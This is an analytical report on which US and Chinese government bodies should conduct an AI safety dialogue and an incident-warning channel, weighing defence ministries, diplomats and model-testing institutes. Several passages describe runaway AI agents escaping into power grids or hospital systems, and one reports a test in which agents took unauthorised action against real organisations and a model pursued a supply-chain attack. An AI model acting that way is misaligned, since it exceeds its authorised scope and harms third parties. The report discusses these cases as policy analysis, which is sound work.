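# Which government bodies should conduct an AI safety dialogue between two states

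## The choice of channel and what depends on it

In an AI safety dialogue between two states, governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as models that help criminals break into computer systems, models that make a biological weapon easier to build, and software agents that act outside their instructions. Once they agree to hold such talks, each government still has to choose the body that will speak for it, and few have one ministry that covers the whole subject. The officials who understand the models are seldom the ones who can make commitments about them, and neither group is necessarily available around the clock.

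The United States and China are the main case. They held talks in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on a new dialogue and on a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end", as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would sit at each end, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

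### The terms

In an official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, both sides speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, who can speak more freely because what they say doesn't bind anyone.

The lead body is the agency that heads a delegation, sets its position and is accountable for the result. Its counterpart is the body it deals with on the other side, and a working group within the delegation may have its own counterpart. Neither government controls whom the other sends, so the two bodies can be very different. At Geneva in 2024, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side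 in 2026 and that his counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng.

A periodic dialogue consists of scheduled meetings with an agenda. An incident channel is a standing arrangement for warning the other government of a serious AI incident. The operator is the body that staffs and maintains the channel, and it may differ from the official who speaks on it. For example, a communications unit can maintain the channel for years before a minister needs to use it. The notification threshold is the agreed level of seriousness at which one side should warn the other.

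The Trump administration uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, in its agreements with China, where the Chinese texts use "AI" for the same technology.

### Why a dialogue and an incident channel are different jobs

The White House listed the dialogue and the channel as separate items after the September summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a Brookings event held in November, also listed them separately. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, and the channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

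A delegation to a periodic dialogue has weeks to prepare, so it can clear its position with every agency that has a stake, choose experts to suit the agenda, and take hard questions back to its government. Whoever sends an urgent warning has incomplete facts and perhaps a few hours. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* passage quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents gaining access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and thought it unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An expert in model testing could explain how an agent came to misbehave, but the sender also has to know what its own armed forces and intelligence services are doing before it can say that no attack is under way.

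Negotiating the rules and operating the channel depend on each other. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out what the November talks should settle: which situations count as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report. These questions need negotiators with time to think, and without answers an operator has no rule for when to send a message. The account adds that notifications build up a record of cases, without which neither side learns how the risks develop. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want a habit of talking established before an emergency.

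That could be a reason to give both jobs to the same people. MacCarthy and Schonander lean this way, describing regular exchanges among technical experts in government agencies, perhaps with a commitment to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happens. This would save time, since people who already know one another will explain a technical fault faster than strangers. But it would not suit LaRoche's case well, because the other side would first ask about intent.

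### The candidates

Defence ministries and armed forces already talk to their foreign counterparts about accidents. US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The article does not list AI among the subjects. A defence channel for AI would extend such contact, through meetings or a direct line.

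A civilian technical channel connects bodies that test AI models, set standards or handle computer emergencies. The American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, a model-testing body in the Commerce Department. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions rather than a single agency.

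Foreign ministries and the White House have the widest remit, so their officials can raise almost any subject. These officials also work closely with the leader who makes the final decisions, but they have to rely on others for technical knowledge. White House and State Department officials led the American team in Geneva.

The case for a finance ministry rests on its access to the other government, since it neither tests models nor commands troops. Treasury Secretary Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and China's commerce ministry placed the September AI talks under the existing economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports.

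An interagency delegation brings together people from several ministries or agencies under one lead body. This addresses the concern that no single ministry knows enough. Each government must still choose the lead body, which sets the delegation's position and is responsible for it.

### Six tests

The same six questions apply to every candidate.

1. Speed in an urgent incident. The clock starts when a company or agency notices that something is wrong and stops when an official in the other capital who can act on the warning has read it. A line that carries a message in seconds is no help if the sender needs two days to get permission.
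2. Breadth of topics. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short first list: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures of reliability that could damage critical infrastructure. The Straits Times adds runaway agents, military use and mass surveillance to the list of shared worries. What matters is how many of these a body can discuss without passing the subject to someone else.
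3. The signal about civilian control. The phrase covers two separate things: civilian leaders' authority over the armed forces, and civilian rather than military direction of AI development. A government may keep its generals firmly under civilian orders and still put its most advanced AI work in military hands. If it sends its defence ministry to lead AI talks, foreign observers may draw conclusions about who directs AI there, and learn nothing about who commands the army.
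4. Technical knowledge. Officials have to tell a serious failure from a trivial one and understand the other side's explanation of it. This knowledge carries a risk of its own. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May 2026 that talks with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property, and the people who know most about the models have the most to give away.
5. Authority to commit the government. Someone has to be able to promise a warning and then make agencies and companies at home supply the information for it. Where the bodies that understand AI models lack power over them, and the bodies with power lack the understanding, there is an expertise-authority gap.
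6. Survival when relations worsen. Governments sometimes cut contact to show displeasure, which may be just when a warning is most needed. In the week of the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, as Mint reports, and the two presidents still met. That is mild evidence in favour of the present arrangement. A dispute in which one side wanted to suspend talks would be a harder trial.

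How much weight each test deserves depends on what the talks are for, and supporters of talks disagree about that. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange testing and safety methods without bargaining, which puts technical knowledge first, although they also want senior officials to take part. They contrast this with the position of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. No testing institute could sign such agreements, so authority matters most if the aim is McGuire's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation, which would make speed and contact with the security ministries more important. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that both men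 expect too much before the two sides have built a minimum of trust. Their advice to start small is persuasive for the periodic dialogue but weaker for the incident channel, because an accident may happen before that trust exists.

### Why speed, breadth and the civilian signal conflict

The first three tests are hard to pass together. The armed forces tend to be fastest, because they keep command centres open at all hours and train people to pass short messages up a fixed chain. Suppose that AI agents from an American company get loose in the control systems of a Chinese power grid, and the Pentagon sends the warning. It arrives quickly, but Chinese officials would suspect the Pentagon if they took the intrusion for an attack. They might trust the message more because the Pentagon knows what American forces are doing, or less because it would have a motive to lie. Either way, using the Pentagon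 as the messenger ties a company's accident to the military, which a civilian sender would have avoided.

A broader channel is slower. A warning about an intrusion can involve company secrets, intelligence sources and military networks, and each agency concerned with one of these will want to see the text before it goes out. Governments can reduce the delay by approving warnings about certain kinds of incident in advance. This requires a notification threshold, and in September Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the US-China channel.

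A broad agenda also makes it harder to present the talks as civilian. If it includes military uses of AI, somebody must be able to speak for the armed forces, and the more prominent that person is, the more military the talks appear. A civilian lead can take up the subject alone, but with some loss of precision. Two accounts of the Shenzhen summit, for example, were too vague for a military planner to derive a rule from. Bessent, a finance minister, announced after the summit that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any major military action, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi spoke only in general terms of keeping AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) records.

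Part of this conflict comes from how governments happen to have arranged their offices. A civilian agency can run a desk day and night, as some computer emergency teams do. The conflict is worst where one existing body has to do everything.

### Official US-China contact on AI, November 2023 to November 2026

The contacts fall into two periods, one under President Joe Biden and one under President Donald Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the May 2026 summit as a chance to restart government talks. The date in the final entry comes from *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November opinion article on what the talks should cover next, gave only the month.

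- November 2023: Biden and Xi Jinping meet in California and agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese delegations discuss AI in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Mid-May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and Bessent then announces plans for talks on AI.
- 19 May 2026: China's foreign ministry confirms that the leaders agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
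- About 20 September 2026: Bessent and He Lifeng chair AI talks in the United States during a round of trade consultations.
- 25–26 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- 10 November 2026: Bessent describes the aims of the next dialogue in a speech in New York.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen.
- 20 November 2026: Bessent announces the two leaders' understanding on human involvement in military action.
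- 27 November 2026: Reported date of the next AI dialogue.

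## Defence ministries and armed forces as the channel

American and Chinese ships and aircraft meet so often that the two armed forces have had to set up ways to communicate, whatever their governments think of each other. They have telephone and video lines between headquarters, yearly policy talks, contacts between regional commanders, and rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These arrangements were not designed for AI, so a government that wanted its defence ministry to lead an AI dialogue would be extending them to a new subject and would inherit their weaknesses.

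### Lines, talks, commanders and rules

The Defense Telephone Link, which dates from a 2008 agreement, connects the Pentagon with the Chinese defence ministry by secure voice and video. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) requires the side that wants a call to send a written proposal first. The proposal names the caller and the person they hope to reach, and gives the reason, the type of line and two possible times. The proposing side should normally give 48 hours' notice. The other side has 24 hours to accept or refuse in writing, and the two should try to complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal.

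In a crisis, either side may ask for a call without notice. If the person it asks for is unavailable, the other side may offer someone else, and the two may use an ordinary line if the secure one fails. However, the time limit for a reply is still 24 hours, even in an emergency. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a government can refuse a call without breaking a commitment.

The two sides are supposed to go over each year's calls at the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a yearly meeting that covers the whole military relationship. Major General Ye Jiang led the Chinese side in Beijing in September 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). He led it again in Washington 15 months later, when he faced an official of a new American administration, as the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China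 Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) records. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.)

A smaller body, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, deals with the communication lines. It met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, with Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon's policy office and Senior Colonel Wang Wei representing the two sides. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Its summary of the Pentagon's statement does not mention AI.

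Regional commanders have a more practical reason to talk, because any collision would involve their own forces. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, held a video call in September 2024 with the head of China's Southern Theater Command. In September 2026 he met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) notes that Yang's Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea.

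The American and Chinese joint staffs, which plan operations for each country's top command, also have a link. General Joe Dunford and General Fang Fenghui signed the agreement for it in Beijing in 2017, and American officials quoted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command expected direct contact between three-star officers to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Contacts that depend on knowing a particular general can end when he loses his position. Fang lost his within weeks of signing, and a Chinese military court later jailed him for corruption.

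Rules for encounters are the fastest part of the defence channel. Officers take the time to agree on them beforehand, so a pilot knows how the other pilot should behave and can act at once without calling anyone. The Chinese and US navies discuss such rules under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. At their Shanghai meeting in November 2026, they reviewed a year's use of a memorandum on safe behaviour in the air and at sea and exchanged ideas for the 2027 agenda, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

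### Who may answer, and with whose permission

The American chain of command is fairly simple. The defence secretary answers to the president and commands the forces under discussion. He can explain what they are doing, though a new agreement with China also involves the White House and the State Department.

China's defence minister has a similar title but no command over the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and takes its orders from the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The defence ministry is part of the State Council, China's cabinet, and sits outside that chain of command. It receives foreign visitors, speaks publicly for the armed forces, and handles matters such as conscription in which the military needs the civilian government. Earlier ministers had a seat on the commission, but Dong Jun took office in December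 2023 without one.

American defence officials therefore do much of their business with the commission's own staff. Ye Jiang was deputy director of its Office for International Military Cooperation, and Wang Wei is deputy director of that office's bureau for the Americas and Oceania. They are closer to the commanders than a ministry official would be. But theirs is a liaison office, which can presumably settle a meeting's date and agenda and pass messages upward. It would need approval from the commission, and possibly from Xi, to say what Chinese forces are doing or promise what they will do.

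Pairing the two defence ministries would thus put an organisation that commands troops opposite one that does not. The commission is the better match for the Pentagon. In an emergency, the American caller would want to reach someone there who already had permission to answer questions. The 2015 rules allow substitutes, which helps if a general is unavailable, but helps less if every possible substitute is waiting for the same approval.

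### Are defence channels fast?

The best recent evidence for using armed forces as a channel comes from South Asia. India and Pakistan keep a hotline between their directors general of military operations, the generals who oversee operations from army headquarters, and their staffs normally speak every week. On 10 May 2025, the fourth day of fighting between the two nuclear-armed states, the Pakistani general spoke to his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time. That evening, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that both sides had agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 17:00. Later that night he accused Pakistan of violations, but the fighting did stop.

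Arranging the military call took three hours and required help from diplomats. According to the Indian foreign ministry's briefing on 13 May, Pakistan's High Commission in Delhi asked the ministry for the call at 12:37. Pakistani officers at first had technical trouble with the hotline, and the Indian general was then available at 15:35. American officials had meanwhile been pressing both governments to stop fighting, although India disputes that they brokered the ceasefire.

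The Indian director general, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that he had tried to reach his counterpart earlier, just after India's first strikes on 7 May, and that the Pakistani side had rebuffed him. The generals and the hotline were the same on 10 May, but by then both governments were ready to stop, and the hotline let them quickly agree on a time.

Cases between the United States and China went worse. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where Chinese forces detained its 24 crew members. American officials complained that their Chinese counterparts did not take their calls in the first hours. Even Ambassador Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, had to go through the foreign ministry. He got his first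 meeting, with an assistant foreign minister, about 12 hours after the collision. The crew left Hainan on 12 April, after Prueher had delivered a carefully worded letter of regret.

The Defense Telephone Link did not exist yet, but the maritime consultative agreement did, and its whole purpose was to prevent and manage such accidents.

By 2023 the US and Chinese militaries also had a hotline. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Three days later the Pentagon's press secretary, Pat Ryder, said that the department had requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, immediately after the shootdown, and that China had declined. China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal on 9 February, saying the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Even if Wei had taken the call, he could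 have told Austin little without asking others, because he had already lost his seat on the Communist Party's Central Military Commission.

Diplomats resumed contact sooner than defence officials did. Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, while Austin did not have a substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024.

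These cases suggest that military channels are fast in a narrower sense than is usually claimed. Officers can send a request within minutes and carry out a decision quickly once their governments have made it, but they have no special power to make a reluctant government answer. An AI accident would probably begin more like February 2023 than like the afternoon of 10 May 2025, with few facts and a suspicious recipient. Chinese officials might be more willing to hear a warning about runaway software than they were to take Austin's call, which concerned something the United States had just done to a Chinese aircraft. The warning would give them information they could use, and they would lose more by refusing it.

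### Are military channels more fragile?

After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures on 5 August 2022. It cancelled three military contacts and suspended five civilian ones.

| Contact | Kind | Action in August 2022 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Military | Cancelled | Video call in September 2024 |
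| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Military | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Maritime consultative agreement meetings | Military | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Civilian | Suspended | Large charter flight in summer 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Civilian | Suspended | No clear date |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | Civilian | Suspended | Ministers met in February 2024 |
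| Counternarcotics | Civilian | Suspended | Working group met in January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Civilian | Suspended | Presidents agreed in November 2022 to resume |

The ministry's list named only meetings, not the telephone line, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, describes the Chinese step as a suspension of the hotline. The omission made little difference in practice, since senior Chinese officers were not returning calls that month, according to American officials. The two sides also lost the yearly review of the line, because it took place at the policy talks. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contact, but use of the line has been limited since then, according to UA.News.

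The table partly supports the view that military channels are more fragile. China "cancelled" military talks but only "suspended" civilian ones, and a presidential order to resume climate talks came within about three months. But counternarcotics cooperation, which is also civilian, did not resume until the same month as the defence policy talks. China cut whatever it thought the United States would miss. That included work on fentanyl, and it could include a civilian AI channel if the Americans valued it as highly.

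Military contact has sometimes grown while relations were getting worse. In 2014, after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the PLA, China left a joint working group on cybersecurity, the contact closest in subject to AI safety. The two governments still agreed on two nonbinding military memoranda, one on notifying each other of major activities and one on behaviour during encounters, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. They created the crisis communications group in 2020, amid quarrels over Covid-19 and the closure of China's consulate in Houston.

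There is also evidence against using this channel. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found Beijing reluctant to reopen crisis communication channels while other dialogue was recovering. In November 2025 the US and Chinese militaries were only gradually restoring contact after months of dispute over trade, which neither military handles, according to Reuters' *US China held maritime security talks in Hawaii Chinese navy says*. That same month, seventeen years after the telephone link, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an agreement with Dong Jun to set up military communication channels, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*.

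Military talks fared better in the most recent dispute. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American chip restrictions of 16 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but two days later American officers attended the maritime talks in Shanghai as planned. However, the presidents were about to meet in Shenzhen, and neither side would have wanted to disrupt that meeting.

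American analysts often explain Chinese reluctance by the purpose of the lines. Chinese officers object to American ships and surveillance flights near their coast, and may feel that a reliable way to manage accidents would make these operations safer and therefore more frequent. If so, much of the lines' fragility comes from their subject and need not carry over to AI. A warning that an American company has lost control of its software, for example, would not help the US Navy operate near China. But if AI were on a defence agenda, talks on it would probably stop along with those on ships and surveillance flights when one side walked out.

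### The memorandum of September 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced the agreement in a statement that dealt separately with a mechanism for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

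No signing of the memorandum had become public by early December, and on 3 December The Korea Times still described a text that the militaries had been working to finalise. The delay seems to be on the American side. According to anonymous sources in a South China Morning Post report of 15 November, relayed by 聯合新聞網, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover, while Beijing appeared keen to finish it.

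There is no public sign that the memorandum covers AI. Xinhua's announcement did not mention AI, and neither did the Chinese defence ministry's description of the November working group. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), the ministry said the group discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. The memorandum's text is not public, so it could still cover AI. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reports that the governments had not disclosed the procedures, the obligations or the officials who would activate the channels.

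The argument over scope matters for AI even if AI is never mentioned. A Chinese analyst quoted by 聯合新聞網 said that the present working groups sit at too low a level, and that existing arrangements can handle a chance encounter between aircraft but not a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. Interfax quotes a source from the same report as saying that there is still no institutionalised crisis management at the level of the top leadership. If an AI system disrupted an early-warning radar, existing arrangements would not cover the incident, and neither would a memorandum confined to ships and aircraft.

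### The AI topics that belong here

Autonomous weapons are the clearest case for involving defence officials. Bessent's wording of the November understanding between Trump and Xi shows why those officials would have to settle the details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him speaking first of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of a ban on autonomy for "major military actions". A ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles without a human approving each shot would break the first rule and probably satisfy the second.

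The people who can turn either version into an instruction work for the armed forces. They would have to decide which weapons it covers, what counts as major, and whether a human must approve each target or may authorise a whole operation. They would also have to consider what the other side could observe, since neither military will show its targeting software to a rival.

AI in nuclear command also belongs in this channel. The understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the many other tasks software might take part in, such as spotting a launch, judging whether it is real, or recommending a response. A president who keeps the final decision could still receive a false warning from a machine and have only minutes to check it. The officers who run these systems could at least discuss which tasks they consider too dangerous to automate. In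 China these officers answer to the Central Military Commission, so the defence ministry could attend such a discussion but could not settle much.

Accidents with military systems are the most ordinary topic and perhaps the most promising. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the drone's mother ship was nearby. The Pentagon protested, and China returned the drone five days later. Nobody was aboard, which kept the stakes low. It would be harder to handle a more autonomous vessel that swerved into a warship's path. The warship's captain would need to know whether it had malfunctioned or was following orders, but would have nobody on board to call by radio. The existing meetings on maritime behaviour could already take this up, with rules on how an uncrewed vessel should identify itself and whom to contact if it stops responding.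 As with other encounter rules, crews could then act without waiting for instructions from their capital.

The defence channel works badly for questions about commercial models. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, points out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a private-sector invention and that no state has a monopoly on it. Defence ministries run their own weapons but not the companies that train the leading models, so an officer who is asked about one of those models has to find a civilian who can answer.

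If a company's AI agents escaped into the computers of a foreign hospital chain, the company would hold the logs showing what happened. A civilian regulator, if one had the power, could order the company to hand over the logs or shut down the agents. The hospitals would need technical instructions from someone they trust. Sending all this through two defence establishments would add an intermediary on each side without making any of these parties unnecessary. The company might also hesitate to give its own military details of its model to pass on to a rival military. The same problems would arise with a warning about a model that helps amateurs make pathogens, except that health agencies would take the place of hospitals.

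Edelman adds that "intergovernmental" generally means that companies are not invited. This applies to a foreign ministry or a treasury as much as to a defence ministry, so by itself it doesn't count against the armed forces. But a civilian agency that already tests a company's models can make up for the company's absence by bringing what it has learned to the talks, which a defence ministry mostly can't do.

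### The case for a defence lead

Advocates of a defence lead can concede most of this and still argue that governments most need a channel for an AI incident that might start a war, and that technical detail comes second in such an incident. Suppose AI agents of unknown origin begin probing a satellite ground station used by Chinese forces during an American naval exercise. The officer in charge has to judge whether an attack is coming. An explanation of how the agents escaped would help him eventually, but he needs to know sooner what the American ships are about to do, and only the Pentagon can tell him.

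The Pentagon can also back up its answer with actions that China can check. It could pause the exercise or pull a ship back, and Chinese radar would show whether it had done so. Being able to check matters a good deal when governments don't believe each other, and no testing institute can offer anything comparable.

The American and Chinese militaries also have an existing working relationship. Their officers met in Hawaii, Canada, Washington and Shanghai between May and November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing in May, the first time since the 1970s that a Pentagon chief had joined a president's visit there, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026). The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based largely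 on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars and former officers, recommends regular communication links between operational units. The Pentagon's usual Chinese contacts work for the commission that Xi chairs, so a message to them passes through fewer offices before reaching him.

This argument supports having the armed forces available during an incident more strongly than it supports putting them in charge of the dialogue. Most AI incidents will not look like the start of a war, and a channel designed for the few that do would leave the rest to people who lack the relevant facts.

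The existing relationship is also weaker than a list of meetings suggests. The Watch, a US military magazine, judged that the talks of 2024 and 2025 did not give the two militaries a reliable link for a crisis. It quotes Kurt Campbell, a senior official under Biden, who wrote that China had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road". Taken literally, that is too strong, since the two navies review a set of such rules every year. But the rules are nonbinding, and the officers who review them spend much of their time on old grievances. The Chinese statement after the Hawaii meeting in May praised communication but also protested against "close-in reconnaissance and harassment". If defence officials led the AI dialogue, delegations would have to sit through such complaints before discussing AI. A uniformed lead would also affect how others see each country's civilian control of AI.

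Advocates could propose a new defence working group that deals only with AI and leaves the reconnaissance flights to others. This would simplify the agenda, but the group would still need a mandate from Washington. Three agencies there have spent the autumn disagreeing about a memorandum, even though the military has handled its subject for decades.

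## AI testing institutes and standards bodies as the channel

In Washington or London, the civilian who can answer questions about a company's AI model probably works at a small government institute that tests advanced models. In China, that person might belong to a state think tank, a research laboratory or a standards committee. These people could talk without going through defence officials, but their governments are least willing to release the information that would help the other side most.

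### What testers could exchange

Definitions of risk are the least sensitive subject for two institutes to discuss. They could agree on what they mean by loss of control, or on how much help with a pathogen makes a model dangerous. Governments already publish many of their definitions, so a rival would learn little beyond which dangers the other side takes seriously. Exact thresholds are more sensitive. If American officials said how good at hacking a model must be before they worry, Chinese readers could infer something about American defences.

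Test methods vary more in how risky they are to share. A tester needs software to run the model, a set of tasks, a way of scoring them, and techniques for getting the model to do its best, which specialists call elicitation. Sharing the software reveals almost nothing sensitive, and the British institute has let anyone download its own, called Inspect, since 2024. Sharing elicitation techniques is riskier because a technique that improves a test score may also improve the product. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This raised performance on many tasks, and developers later built it into the standing instructions of some models. The tasks can be sensitive too. A good test of whether a model helps with nerve agents contains expert knowledge about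 nerve agents, and anyone trying to build a dangerous model could use the test to measure progress.

Test results reveal more about particular companies. Once a model is on sale, the other government can run its own tests, so sharing a result discloses little. But a result for an unreleased model would show a rival how far the company has got and which of its safeguards fail.

Descriptions of incidents are usually the most sensitive information to share. A useful one explains how an AI agent escaped, which systems it reached and what stopped it. It may disclose an unpatched security hole, and it shows how quickly the sender's government noticed. A shorter version could leave out the cause and give only the signs to look for, which are most of what the other side needs in the first hours.

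This order holds only within a single subject. Full results from a test for biased answers would be safer to share than the methods of a test on nerve agents.

### Two allies test the same models

The US and UK institutes have gone further than any other pair in testing models together. On 1 April 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the institutes, as Donelan told the UK Parliament. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, work together on research and look into exchanging staff. They would also share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and contracts, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The contracts matter because the institutes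 depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and a company can set conditions on who sees the results.

The first test, that autumn, was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because each institute had run its own tests. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found the results on biology and on the model's safeguards alarming.

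In December 2024 the institutes published a second test, of OpenAI's o1. The American team gave o1 forty public hacking puzzles and ten attempts at each. It solved 45 per cent at least once, and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them from a private collection. o1 succeeded on 79 per cent of the challenges suitable for a technical person without security training, and the best older model succeeded on 90 per cent. At the next level, for an apprentice in cybersecurity, both scored 46 per cent (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

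The public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1's score on apprentice-level tasks as 36 per cent. Allies can settle a discrepancy between this and another reported figure with a phone call, but a rival state might wonder which of the two was produced for it to see.

Overall, o1 performed about as well as existing models, but somewhat better on cryptography puzzles. The institutes called their findings preliminary. They had limited time, and the early version they received had trouble using software tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher.

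The British and American institutes compared methods and helped each other interpret the findings, but they ran their tests independently. Britain published none of its biology results, although it may have given them to the Americans privately. If two close allies find separate tests sufficient, rivals could start the same way. Each government would test its own country's models and compare methods with the other, and neither would need to hand over a model.

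The American tests were also not entirely civilian. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, helped review o1's actions in the hacking tests. A Chinese tester might reasonably wonder whether intelligence agencies would also read anything sent to the American institute.

Britain's institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one has been CAISI since June 2025. The wider international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to Yaqi Li's China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The partnership between the British and American institutes survived these changes. In a statement on its agreements with both institutes, OpenAI described how they had tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Britain reached a similar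 agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026.

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It produced no complete exploits on a set of 41 tasks, while the leading American models produced 20 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In another test, the evaluators gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

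Chinese and American testers might discuss findings like these. But the institutes produced them as outsiders examining a competitor's product, and a Chinese official might reasonably read them as intelligence on Chinese industry.

The British institute, UK AISI, has also caused an incident. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). If the targets had been Chinese, the testers would have been the best people to explain what happened. Their willingness to publish suggests that a government can release a fairly detailed account of an incident once the immediate danger has passed.

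### CAISI and the American laboratories

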